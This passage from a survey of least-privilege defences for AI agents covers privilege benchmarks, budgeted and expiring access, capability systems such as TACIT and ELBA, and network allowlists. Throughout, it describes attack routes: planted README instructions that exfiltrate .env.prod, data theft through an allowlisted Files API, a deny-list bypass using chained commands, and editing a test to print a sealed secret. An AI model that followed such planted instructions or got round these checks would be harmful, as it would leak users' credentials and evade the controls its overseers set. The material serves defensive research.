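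The figures for tool choice probably overstate the danger. Any tool outside the expected set counts as over-privileged, even if it only reads harmless information. In the shopping tasks, no model matched the expected set more than 2.2% of the time, which suggests that the set is defined very strictly. The figures for skill choice are more convincing because a skill counts as over-privileged only if it has a higher privilege level than the task needs.

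### Showing agents how powerful a tool is

A model that reads only tool descriptions may not notice which tool has the most authority. To test whether telling it would help, Parkinson and colleagues reran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios with eight models in October 2026, adding a note such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10" to each tool description. Nothing enforced these ratings. For comparison, some runs had a least-privilege instruction instead, some had both the instruction and the notes, and some had neutral notes about each tool's typical response time.

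| Model | Over-privileged, no notes | Over-privileged, privilege notes | Safely completed, no notes | Safely completed, privilege notes | Safely completed, instruction | Safely completed, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
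| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Safe completion means the agent finished the task without using any stronger tool. The privilege notes reduced over-privileged choices most in Qwen3.5-397B, by 19.3 percentage points. The neutral notes didn't help any model and made two clearly worse, so the improvement came from the information about privilege and not just from extra text.

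However, the notes mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. Using a stronger tool no longer counts as over-privileged once the agent has tried all three standard tools, even though calling any of them again would have worked. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without notes, it switched to a stronger tool after an error from one standard tool. With notes, it used the same stronger tool after errors from all three standard tools. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool and succeeded. The instruction tells agents to retry at the same level of privilege, which probably explains much of the difference.

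Together, the notes and the instruction raised Qwen3.5-397B's safe completion rate from 18.8% to 51.1%, the largest gain in the study. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the instruction alone. Claude often tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but counts as an incomplete task. Llama-3.1-8B got worse, largely because it responded to errors by calling tools that didn't exist.

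These notes were unusually informative because their costs distinguished the standard tools from the stronger ones in every scenario. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random values, two small models still improved. That is reassuring about honest labeling mistakes, but it also suggests that models may follow a wrong label. Someone who can edit a tool's description could give a dangerous tool a low cost, so the labels have to come from a source that an attacker can't change.

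*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* tested six models on permission lists published by Google and Microsoft. The models had to choose among grants that were all sufficient for a task. They picked the one covering the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed.

### Access that expires

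The experiments so far concern what agents choose to do with access they already have. An agent can instead start with less access and receive more for short periods. Surapani and colleagues call this just-in-time access, in which software issues a credential only when a specific action needs it.

An agent must prove its identity before it can request its first credential. If that proof also gave access to every resource, an attacker would only need to steal it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend a separate identity credential that gives no access by itself. A server uses it to recognise the agent, then checks the user, the policy and the requested action before issuing another credential.

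Parts of this already exist. An app connected to GitHub can get a token that lasts one hour and works only for named repositories and permissions. The repository limit would have helped against the GitHub attacks described earlier. The time limit helps less, because an agent can easily copy a repository within an hour.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, published in October 2026 by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, proposes a more flexible version in which an agent starts with little access and can get more during a task, as in Progent, but any extra access uses up part of a limited budget. An issuer, which is ordinary software outside the model, grants the access and deducts from the budget. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, and it can give access back early to use less.

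The table gives the main terms, with the proposal's illustrative numbers and one way to apply them to the payment repair.

| Term | Meaning | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has, without charge | The shop's source code and documentation |
| Envelope | The most it can get unless its owner changes the policy | Everything in `~/work`, plus the network |
| Ceiling | Combinations that one session may never include | Untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out |
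| Lease | The time limit on extra access | 60 minutes to read a folder, 20 to change it |
| Budget | What the agent can spend on extra access | 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

The ceiling in the table follows Meta's Rule of Two, which lets an agent combine any two of those three properties but not all three.

The basic price depends on what the access lets the agent do. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3, and administering (changing settings or other people's permissions) 9. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so administrative access lasts less than 7 minutes.

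The issuer adds up the weights of all the extra access the agent holds and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination of three properties that the session already has. With one property, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5; with two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. The third would make φ equal to 1 and the result infinite, and a separate check refuses that request regardless of the budget.

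Repeated requests also use up more of the budget. The issuer multiplies the weight of each new grant by 1 plus an amount for each earlier request, including refused ones. That amount starts at 0.25 and halves every 30 minutes. When the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra access. If the remaining budget is too small for a request that the policy otherwise allows, the issuer can ask the owner to add to it.

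The idea of limiting access with a budget is older than AI agents. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed risk tokens for intelligence staff. Later designers worried that people would find such budgets a burden. An agent doesn't get tired of weighing how much of its budget each step would use, but it has no natural reason to save that budget, so the issuer has to enforce the limit.

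### What the payment repair would cost

The calculation depends on how the developer labels her files. Suppose she labels passwords as sensitive but her source code as ordinary, and doesn't count editing a local file as sending data out. The agent has read the library's README, so its session includes untrusted text and the multiplier is 1.5.

The error trace leads to `~/work/common`, and the agent gets permission to read it, which uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Five minutes later, it asks to change the folder as well. The earlier request multiplies the weight of the new permission by 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−5/30), or about 1.22. Together, the two permissions use 1.5 × (1 + 3 × 1.22), or about 7 units a minute. If the agent finishes the repair ten minutes later and returns both, it has used 5 × 1.5 + 10 × 7 = 77.5 units. Because the budget refills meanwhile, about 580 of the 600 units remain.

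The developer never mentioned `common`, but the envelope she chose included it, so the repair goes ahead without a permission prompt.

Suppose the README leads the agent to request `.env.prod` before it has any other extra access. The passwords are sensitive, so the session would include two of the three properties and the multiplier would be 3. Reading the file would use 1 × 3 = 3 units a minute, well within the agent's budget. The ceiling would then block any request for network access to reach the "diagnostics" address. If the agent had used the network earlier, the ceiling would block access to the password file instead.

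Different labels would change the outcome. If the developer marked all her source code as sensitive and classed every edit as a forbidden action, an agent that had read the README could no longer repair the code. The ceiling depends on these labels being right, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa list reliable labelling as an open problem.

### What remains after access ends

Even if the agent gives up its access to `.env.prod` after one second, the passwords it has read are still in its context, so the proposal keeps each property attached to the session after the access ends. A session that has included sensitive data keeps that property until the harness discards its context. Helper agents inherit the same properties, and an agent can't remove them by starting a fresh session on its own.

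In the proposal's simulation, an agent receives a planted instruction to publish a user's private code. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out and the issuer revokes access to all of them. About 15 minutes later, the agent tries again to send data to a public repository. The issuer refuses because the session has already included private code.

Telling ChatGPT to forget information doesn't remove it, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), and the information can survive indirectly in later messages that refer to it. Long-term memory creates a related problem. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that store facts for agents between sessions. When they marked a stored policy as revoked and added a replacement, none of the systems enforced the change by default, so they could still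 return the old policy, which led agents to take unsafe actions.

*ClawMMU* (2026) describes a way to deal with copies that a harness can't easily find and delete. Each page of memory has a counter that goes up by one whenever its owner revokes or corrects the page. Anything the agent derives from the page, such as a summary, records the counter's value at that time. The system compares the two numbers before using the summary. If the developer revokes a page of tax data whose counter is 0, the counter becomes 1, and the system rejects any summary that recorded 0. This works for memory that the system controls, but it can't retrieve a password that has already reached an attacker.

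Keeping properties attached to a session has a similar gap. An agent could copy the passwords into a test log inside the shop folder, where a new session might treat them as ordinary project text. The proposal relies on a session's memory disappearing when the session ends, but a coding agent's main job is to change files, and those files remain.

The rule can also block legitimate work. A session that has read both a public issue and private code can't publish a fix, even if the fix contains nothing private. The owner would have to approve an exception or have something trusted clean the material before passing it to another session.

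### An untested proposal

Nobody has tested elastic least privilege with a real agent. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers in their simulation to make the mechanism easy to see. The labelling study by Parkinson and colleagues supports one part of the idea, because some models changed their behaviour when they saw a cost. But those costs were fixed and weren't charged to the agents. The labels also reflected how sensitive the data was, which the 1, 3 and 9 weights don't.

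The proposal would be hard to build on a personal computer. Its guarantees hold only if the agent can't reach a file without going through the issuer. An agent with ambient authority can open the file from the shell without paying, so the issuer would need a sandbox to enforce its decisions. Ending a lease is also difficult because Unix-like systems normally check permission when a program opens a file, and a program that already has it open can keep reading. The harness might have to stop the program when the lease ends, perhaps in the middle of a test.

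### Whether reading should be cheapest

The weights reflect how much an action can change. In the proposal, power "deliberately does not capture confidentiality", and private data is left to the multiplier and the ceiling. This makes sense for preventing damage, and it keeps the weights low enough for an agent to search for the right files.

Charging by the minute is a poor way to prevent leaks. In the payment example, the agent is charged 3 units a minute for reading the live shop's passwords and 4.5, before any surcharge, for permission to change the harmless rounding function. A 60-minute lease does little to limit a leak, because the agent can read the passwords in less than a second. The per-minute charge reflects how long an agent could do harm, but for theft, which files it reads matters more. The 2004 proposal came closer to measuring this, since its basic token represented the risk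 of letting a typical cleared person see one document for a day.

Choosing a permission often means trading off how much an agent can read against how much it can change. In an example from *Incomparable Minima*, an agent needs basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's database service, and either of two permissions would suffice. One covers 286 operations, 144 of which can change something. The other, which Google labels read-only, covers more services and 565 operations, 61 of which can change something. The first is probably safer for someone worried about theft and the second for someone worried about damage, so giving each permission a single score would hide the tradeoff.

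A higher penalty on every read would discourage the search for `common` as well as the theft of `.env.prod`. A better design would penalize access to secrets separately. Tu and Tu do something like this in training, where they score access to secrets separately from writing and give that access an extra penalty.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend that anything irreversible either fall under the ceiling or need approval each time. The developer could do this by requiring her approval for every read of `.env.prod` and leaving `~/.ssh` and `~/tax` outside the envelope. But if she forgot to label a sensitive file inside `~/work`, the agent could read it for the same 1.5 units a minute as `common`, and the ceiling wouldn't stop it from sending the contents out.

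## Object-capability designs for agents

A lease or a budget can't restrain an agent that can open any file by naming it. Object-capability systems remove that ability by letting a program use a file, a network connection or another program only if it holds a reference to it, which it can't create from a name alone. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966, and Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) refined them into the object-capability model.

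### Four ways to get a reference

The model allows a program to obtain a reference in only four ways. The table applies them to the payment example, where a small launcher program starts the agent for the developer.

| Rule | How a program gets a reference | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | It has the reference when the system starts | The launcher can reach the developer's whole home folder |
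| Creation | It creates something and gets the only reference to it | The agent creates a test log |
| Endowment | Its creator gives it some references at the start | The launcher starts the agent with a reference to `~/work/shop` |
| Introduction | A program that can reach both it and a resource sends it a reference to the resource | The launcher later sends the agent a reference to `~/work/common` |

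In an object-capability design, every reference to an existing resource comes from something that already had one. If the launcher never passes on a reference to `~/.ssh`, the agent can't reach the keys, whatever instructions it reads.

These rules prevent the confused deputy problem in Hardy's compiler, because the user has no reference to the billing file to pass to the compiler. Similarly, the README's author can include the path of an SSH key but not a reference to the key, because the README is a text file.

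Object-capability rules don't stop an agent from misusing the references it holds. If the launcher gives the agent both `.env.prod` and an open network connection, instructions in a README can still lead it to send the file over that connection.

### File descriptors in Capsicum

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. It builds on file descriptors, which already work much like capabilities, but an ordinary Unix process can also open files by name.

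Capsicum closes that route with capability mode, which Help Net Security's *Capsicum* describes as a sandbox that denies access to global namespaces. These are sets of names, such as file paths, that all processes normally share. A process in capability mode can use the descriptors it holds, and a descriptor for a folder lets it open files inside that folder. Each descriptor carries specific rights, such as reading without writing, which the process can reduce but not extend. A process can't leave capability mode, and any process it starts is in that mode too.

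For the payment repair, the launcher could open `~/work/shop` and start the agent's commands in capability mode with only that folder's descriptor. When the error trace led to `common`, the launcher could open that folder too and send its descriptor to a running process. With Landlock, the harness would have to restart the command under wider rules.

Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, explains why ordinary accounts are poorly suited to sharing individual items. Traditional Unix systems protect users from one another, but people today may want to share a single contact or let someone manage one calendar. A developer who wants an agent to fix one function needs to grant similarly narrow access.

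### Granting access by choosing a file

*Capsicum*, the designers' announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper, says that applications, and eventually users, should decide which rights to pass on. File pickers already let users do this. When someone uploads a photo to a website, the browser opens a window that lists her files. The website has no access to the list and receives only the photo she selects. Her click identifies the file and grants access to it, so the browser doesn't need a separate permission prompt. Sandboxed Mac apps open files in a similar way.

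A harness could do the same for an agent. After the payment test failed, it could show the error trace, open a picker and pass the agent a reference to the folder the developer chose. An ordinary prompt shows a path the agent has proposed, and a tired user only has to click "Yes". If the harness used a picker instead, the README's author would have to get the developer to find and select her own private key, and pickers usually hide names that start with a dot, such as `.ssh`.

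Selection works less well when the agent has to explore. Few people would pick dozens of source files one at a time, so the developer would probably choose the whole `shop` folder and hand over `.env.prod` with it.

### Programs that hold references

A program written by a language model can hold an unforgeable reference while it runs, although the model itself can't, because it produces only text, which anyone can copy. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses this idea by having an agent act through short Scala programs. TACIT runs as an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it. It runs only programs that pass the Scala compiler's checks, and those programs can reach files, the network and other software only through TACIT's library.

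In this simplified example, the library function `requestFileSystem` gives a program a reference to one folder, called `fs`:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/home/dev/work/common") { fs =>
  val code = fs.access("rounding.js").read()
  println(code)
}
```

The code between the braces can open anything inside `common`, but the library stops it with an error if it tries a path outside that folder. The reference becomes invalid at the closing brace. Similar functions let a program run listed commands or contact listed hosts.

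A program might try to keep the reference for later:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/home/dev/work/common") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("rounding.js").read()
}
later()
```

Here the code between the braces returns a function that would read the file when called, instead of reading it immediately. Scala's experimental capture checking feature records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. This function's type includes `fs`, which exists only between the braces, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. The model receives the error message and can try again. Agents made this kind of mistake in the researchers' tests, for example by trying to return a list of open files.

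TACIT also compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode", which forbids language features that could hide a capability from the compiler.

One weakness is that the agent's program supplies the folder name. Odersky and colleagues don't describe any check on which folders it may request, so a program written under the README's influence could ask for `~/.ssh`. That is close to the ambient authority that capabilities are supposed to replace. In another of their examples, an agent compares legal contracts in an environment that a person has already reviewed. The environment contains one document database and one output file, and the agent's code can't request more. The developer could get similar protection if TACIT refused any folder she hadn't listed.

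### Using a secret without seeing it

TACIT treats files under designated paths as classified. When a program reads one, it gets a sealed `Classified` value instead of ordinary text. Suppose the developer has designated `.env.prod`, and the program already has access to the shop folder:

```scala
val secret = readClassified("/home/dev/work/shop/.env.prod")
val size = secret.map(text => text.length)  // accepted
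secret.map(text => println(text))           // rejected
```

The `map` operation applies a function to the hidden text and seals the result. It accepts only pure functions, which hold no capabilities and so can't print, write to a file or contact a server. Counting characters is pure, but printing requires an output capability, so the compiler rejects the last line.

If a program prints the sealed value, the agent receives `Classified(****)`, while the developer sees the real text in her terminal. The model can therefore write code that uses a password without the password entering its context.

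An operating-system sandbox alone can't stop an agent from leaking private data. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent may have permission both to read a private file and to contact the company that runs its model. The leak occurs when text passes from one permitted operation to the other without crossing the sandbox's boundary.

When a task requires a model to interpret the classified text, a program can send it to a second model that the user trusts, typically one on her own machine. That model has no tools, and TACIT seals its answer too.

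### The safety test

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample Scala project with a folder of API keys, classified documents and a database. They paired 12 legitimate tasks with 10 prompt injections each, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets, either directly or while pretending to be someone such as a system administrator. They ran all 131 trials on two models, both with classification and with the secrets as ordinary text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

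| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified | Claude Sonnet 4.6, unclassified | MiniMax M2.5, classified | MiniMax M2.5, unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, 120 injection trials | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Secure, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Secure, all 131 trials | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Ten of the 13 leaks without classification came from malicious requests by the user. A developer is entitled to see her own passwords, so the injection trials are more relevant to the payment example. In those trials, Sonnet leaked nothing without classification and MiniMax leaked secrets three times.

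Odersky and colleagues argue that even good models need this protection, because attackers have still succeeded against real products. They also expect companies to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, where simple mistakes would probably cause serious vulnerabilities.

No leaks in 131 trials would, by itself, be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3%. The compiler gives a better reason for confidence, because it applies the same rules whichever model wrote the code. Machine-checked proofs cover the core of capture checking, but not yet safe mode. The guarantee also excludes subtler leaks, such as a program revealing through its running time whether a password starts with a certain letter.

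Sonnet's lower completion rate without classification may be an artefact of the test, because Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

The researchers also ran TACIT with two other models on the AgentDojo benchmark. The benchmark counted one of 1,926 attacks as successful. In that attack, the agent booked the correct hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker recommended a different one. TACIT completed between 40% and 69% of the user's tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. On office tasks with o4-mini, it completed 53%, compared with 81% for CaMeL, an information-flow system covered later.

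### How much useful work agents can do

Odersky and colleagues used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, to test whether writing Scala hurts models' performance. Each model did the same tasks with ordinary tool calls and with typed Scala programs, ten times per task.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
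| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala did slightly better every time. The paper attributes this to the compiler's error messages and the clearer structure of the data that tools return. For every model, fewer than 8% of programs needed a retry.

The more relevant test for a coding agent is SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of them with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five issues that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that shell habits are harder to express through TACIT's library. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model.

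*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, had less favourable results. It lets a program contain gaps that a model fills with code when execution reaches them, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% this way and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which understates a gap of 14 percentage points. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs that DeepSeek wrote for retail tasks and 89% of those that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, wrote for telecom tasks. LACUNA requires models to write a different kind of code, so these results don't overturn TACIT's, but they do suggest that the loss in performance depends on how well a model writes Scala.

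### Path tokens that can only be narrowed

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use the language Haskell instead. In their system, ELBA, a program can't request a folder by name. The surrounding application hands it a path token, a value of type `Path` that gives access to one folder and everything in it. The agent's code might then look like this:

```haskell
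repair :: Path -> RIO ()
repair common = do
  code <- readRIO (common // "rounding.js")
  writeRIO (common // "rounding.js") (correct code)
```

The `//` operator narrows a token, here from the `common` folder to one file inside it, and no operation widens one. If the agent writes `readRIO "/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519"`, the compiler rejects the program because `readRIO` requires a `Path` and the code supplies a string. If the agent tries to leave the folder with `common // "../../.ssh"`, the program compiles but the operation fails at run time. The operator also follows symbolic links, so a planted link to the keys fails in the same way.

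The type `RIO` permits only operations on files that the program can reach through a token. The agent can use any Haskell code that only computes a value, but it can't contact the network unless the developer adds a network operation. The agent can also start a helper with a narrower token than its own.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this is more robust than matching the text of shell commands. According to a bug report they cite, Claude Code in March 2026 checked only the first of the commands joined with `&&` against its deny list, so a forbidden command could run if it followed an allowed one.

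They didn't measure how well the path tokens work. Their main experiment used the same language-based approach to enforce information-flow rules in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. As a worst case, they made helper agents obey any planted instruction they read. With the rules on, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks on each of four models. Without them, 16% to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The rules also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

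### Checking each operation as it runs

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) puts the checks in the software that runs the agent, so the model doesn't have to write Scala or Haskell. The runtime keeps a record of each agent process's capabilities. For each capability, the record lists a resource, such as a folder, and what the process may do with it. It can also include an expiry date or a maximum number of uses.

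Before an operation touches a resource, the runtime checks that the process's capability, any limit set for the current task, the required policy or human approval, and the remaining budget all allow it. A user's approval can't replace a missing capability, and making a tool visible to the model doesn't authorise its use. An agent can pass a capability to a helper unchanged or narrowed, but never widened.

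This differs from the pure model because the agent still names a resource and the runtime looks up whether the agent may use it. But the runtime checks the agent's own record, whereas an ordinary operating system checks the user's account. *AGENTCAP* (2026) has a similar design, in which a gateway checks a capability for every tool call and helpers can't exceed the authority of the agent that started them.

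Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 tasks with scripted actions. It let none of the 119 recorded effects exceed the agent's authority and refused none that were permitted. On the same tasks, a simple wrapper around the tools and a wrapper that asked for confirmation each let 20 unauthorised effects through. Zhang had deliberately left parts out of both wrappers, so these figures don't measure the security of real products. When Zhang turned off the rule in Agent libOS that narrows a helper's authority, one unauthorised effect got through.

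The test used scripted actions, so it measures whether the runtime enforces its rules, not how a model behaves. In 12 further runs with one real model on a small set of prepared tasks, the agent stayed within its authority and completed the task every time.

### Shell commands

All three systems lose much of their control once an agent can run ordinary programs. A TACIT program can start a command such as `npm test`, but the Scala compiler doesn't check the JavaScript that the command runs. An infected package could therefore read the SSH keys during the test.

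Prompted by the README, the agent itself could get around classification by editing the payment test to print `.env.prod` and then running the test. TACIT seals the file only when a program reads it through the library, so the test's output would reach the agent as ordinary text.

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler cannot check what external commands do. They recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. They give `sbt`, Scala's build tool, as one example of a safe command. That seems optimistic for an agent that can edit the project, because `sbt` runs code from the project's build files.

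Zhou and colleagues reply that an agent that can already compute in Haskell doesn't need a separate interpreter. That works for sorting a list or editing a file, but not for the payment repair, because its test is a program in another language and ELBA's file operations can't run it. Zhang doesn't claim to provide a kernel-grade sandbox, and warns that an authorised interpreter can run Git with the user's full authority, bypassing the runtime's Git controls.

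Capsicum is stronger here because the kernel applies capability mode to every process the test starts. A coding agent that uses one of the language-based systems would still need a similar sandbox around its commands.

### Software that expects ambient access

Most existing programs open files by name, which fails in capability mode. Watson and colleagues adapted several FreeBSD utilities and the Chromium browser to work with Capsicum. The shop's test runner would need similar changes, or a helper that turns the file names it uses into descriptors. Modern projects depend on hundreds of packages, so few developers would do this by hand.

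Language-based designs shift the work to writing the agent's tools. According to Odersky and colleagues, TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, written once. The airline and retail tools needed a few hundred lines each, about as many as the tool descriptions they replaced, and agents can help write them. Older capability languages required programmers to pass each capability through every function that needed it. Scala can pass capabilities automatically, which makes existing code easier to adapt.

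The agent also has to give up its other tools, because with an ordinary shell it could ignore the library and open `.env.prod` directly. In the SWE-bench test, the model could use only TACIT. ELBA requires more, because its guarantee covers a whole application only if the developer writes all of it in Haskell, including the code that manages the agent.

### The trusted second model

If the main model must not see a document, another model has to do any work that requires understanding it. The developer would need to run that second model herself or find a provider she trusts, and a model small enough for a laptop may not do the work as well. The compiler can ensure that the second model gets no tools, but the model's operator has to ensure that it doesn't retain the text between requests.

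Odersky and colleagues treat this model as optional. In their safety test, agents used one to summarise incident reports and to anonymise employee reviews. Zhao and colleagues let the trusted model write new code after it has seen the document, but the compiler still prevents that code from using the network or disk.

The payment agent does not need to understand `.env.prod`, so the developer could classify the file without a second model. Classifying the shop's source code would be much less practical, because the trusted model would have to do most of the repair.

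### Who hands over the references

None of these systems can determine that fixing a rounding error in `shop` requires access to `common`. Zhao and colleagues say that "the developer must supply" least authority, which the compiler then enforces. In their AgentDojo tests, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. They warn that attackers can exploit capabilities a program doesn't need, and that the compiler doesn't block an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

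Odersky and colleagues expect people to review an agent's environment before it starts. Advance review suits the contract comparison, where the documents are known beforehand, but the developer would have approved an environment without `common`.

The table shows how the designs would probably handle the payment repair if the developer handed over only `~/work/shop` at the start. For TACIT, it assumes that she has classified only `.env.prod` and that the agent's programs may request any folder, command or host.

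| Agent's action | TACIT | ELBA's path tokens | Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the function in `common` | Allowed if the program requests the folder | Blocked until the application passes a second token | Blocked until someone grants a capability |
| Read `.env.prod` | The program gets a sealed value | Allowed, because it is inside `shop` | Allowed, unless a deny rule covers it |
| Read `~/.ssh` | Allowed if the program requests the folder | Blocked | Blocked |
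| Run the payment test | Allowed if the program requests the command, but outside the compiler's checks | Impossible with file operations alone | Needs permission to run commands, and the test then has the user's authority |
| Send data to the "diagnostics" address | Allowed for unsealed data if the program requests the host | Impossible with file operations alone | Blocked, unless someone has registered the address or the agent can run commands |

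The path tokens and Agent libOS protect the SSH keys even if no one has listed them as sensitive, but they make the agent wait for access to `common`. TACIT lets the repair continue, but it protects the keys only if the developer has classified them.

Instead of the whole `shop` folder, she could have the launcher give the agent separate references to the source code, the tests and the library's documentation, with the documentation read-only. The agent then could not reach `.env.prod`, although it sits in the same project. When the trace led to `common`, she could select that folder in a picker and let the repair continue. The test would run in a sandbox with the same folders and no network connection. This comes close to the ideal grants, but she has to know her project well enough to divide it up, and she may leave out a settings file that the test needs.

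## Restricting where data can go after it is read

Even with a separate reference for each folder, the payment agent would need access to the shop's source code for the repair, and a thief might want that code too. A limit on reading can't protect a file that the task requires. The developer can instead let the agent read widely and restrict where the data goes afterwards, by limiting which servers the agent can contact or by tracking private data as it moves.

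### A proxy with a list of allowed sites

One Claude Code setting turns off the sandbox's file restrictions but keeps its network restrictions. Shell commands can then read and write anything the user can, but they can connect only to listed domains. Anthropic offers it for people who mainly want to control where commands connect.

Suppose the payment agent follows an instruction in the README to send `.env.prod` to the "diagnostics" address with `curl`, a program that makes web requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the mechanism that would stop this. It works roughly as follows.

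1. The harness starts `curl` in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. The only way out leads to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards network traffic.
2. `curl` asks the proxy to connect it to the "diagnostics" server.
3. The proxy looks for the server's name on the list, which might contain the npm registry and the payment provider's test server.
4. The name isn't there, so Claude Code asks the developer about it. If she refuses, the proxy makes no connection and the passwords stay on her machine.

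Like the sandbox's file rules, the list of allowed sites covers only shell commands, so it doesn't limit Claude Code's own tool for fetching web pages. By default, the proxy relies on the server name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could name an allowed site while reaching another, and recommends a proxy that inspects the traffic where this matters. Turning off the file restrictions leaves startup scripts and Claude Code's settings unprotected.

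### Theft through an approved site

A site on the allowlist may accept data from anyone. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, that planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own Files API, which the default network settings allowed. Anthropic closed his vulnerability report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days later it confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed a process error.

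Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the same weakness turned up in Cowork in January 2026. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so Anthropic couldn't remove the API's address from the list. Instead, it added a proxy that accepts API requests only if they carry the session's own token, which blocks requests that use an attacker's key. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix, in which the sandbox would communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list as a "capability grant", because an entry gives the agent every function the site offers.

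Anthropic could fix this because it runs both the agent and the service, but doing the same for a code-hosting site where anyone can open an account would be harder. Allowing only requests that fetch pages wouldn't be enough. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki. The paper argues that a fixed list is either insecure or too strict, since an otherwise harmless request becomes a leak if its address contains a secret.

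### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the proposal for elastic least privilege borrowed, allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three has to work under supervision, for example with human approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but is stricter, because "changing state" can include editing a file.

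The payment agent needs all three. Meta's example of a coding agent gives up untrustworthy input by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. With that filter, the payment agent would lose the README and probably most of the code in the shop's dependencies. Without private data, it couldn't open the shop. If it couldn't change anything or use the network, it could only suggest a repair, and the developer would have to approve each edit and connection.

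Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. The payment agent could read the library's documentation online, then permanently lose its network connection before it opens the shop's code. That would work if the test runs offline. If the test contacts the payment provider, or the error trace leads to a library whose documentation the agent hasn't read, the agent needs a fresh session or the developer's approval.

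Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The rule is also coarse, since it counts a session as having private data whether the session has opened one ordinary source file or the passwords.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. Each FIDES label records whether the data comes from a trusted source and who may read it.

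When an agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every input was trusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read x, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read y, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

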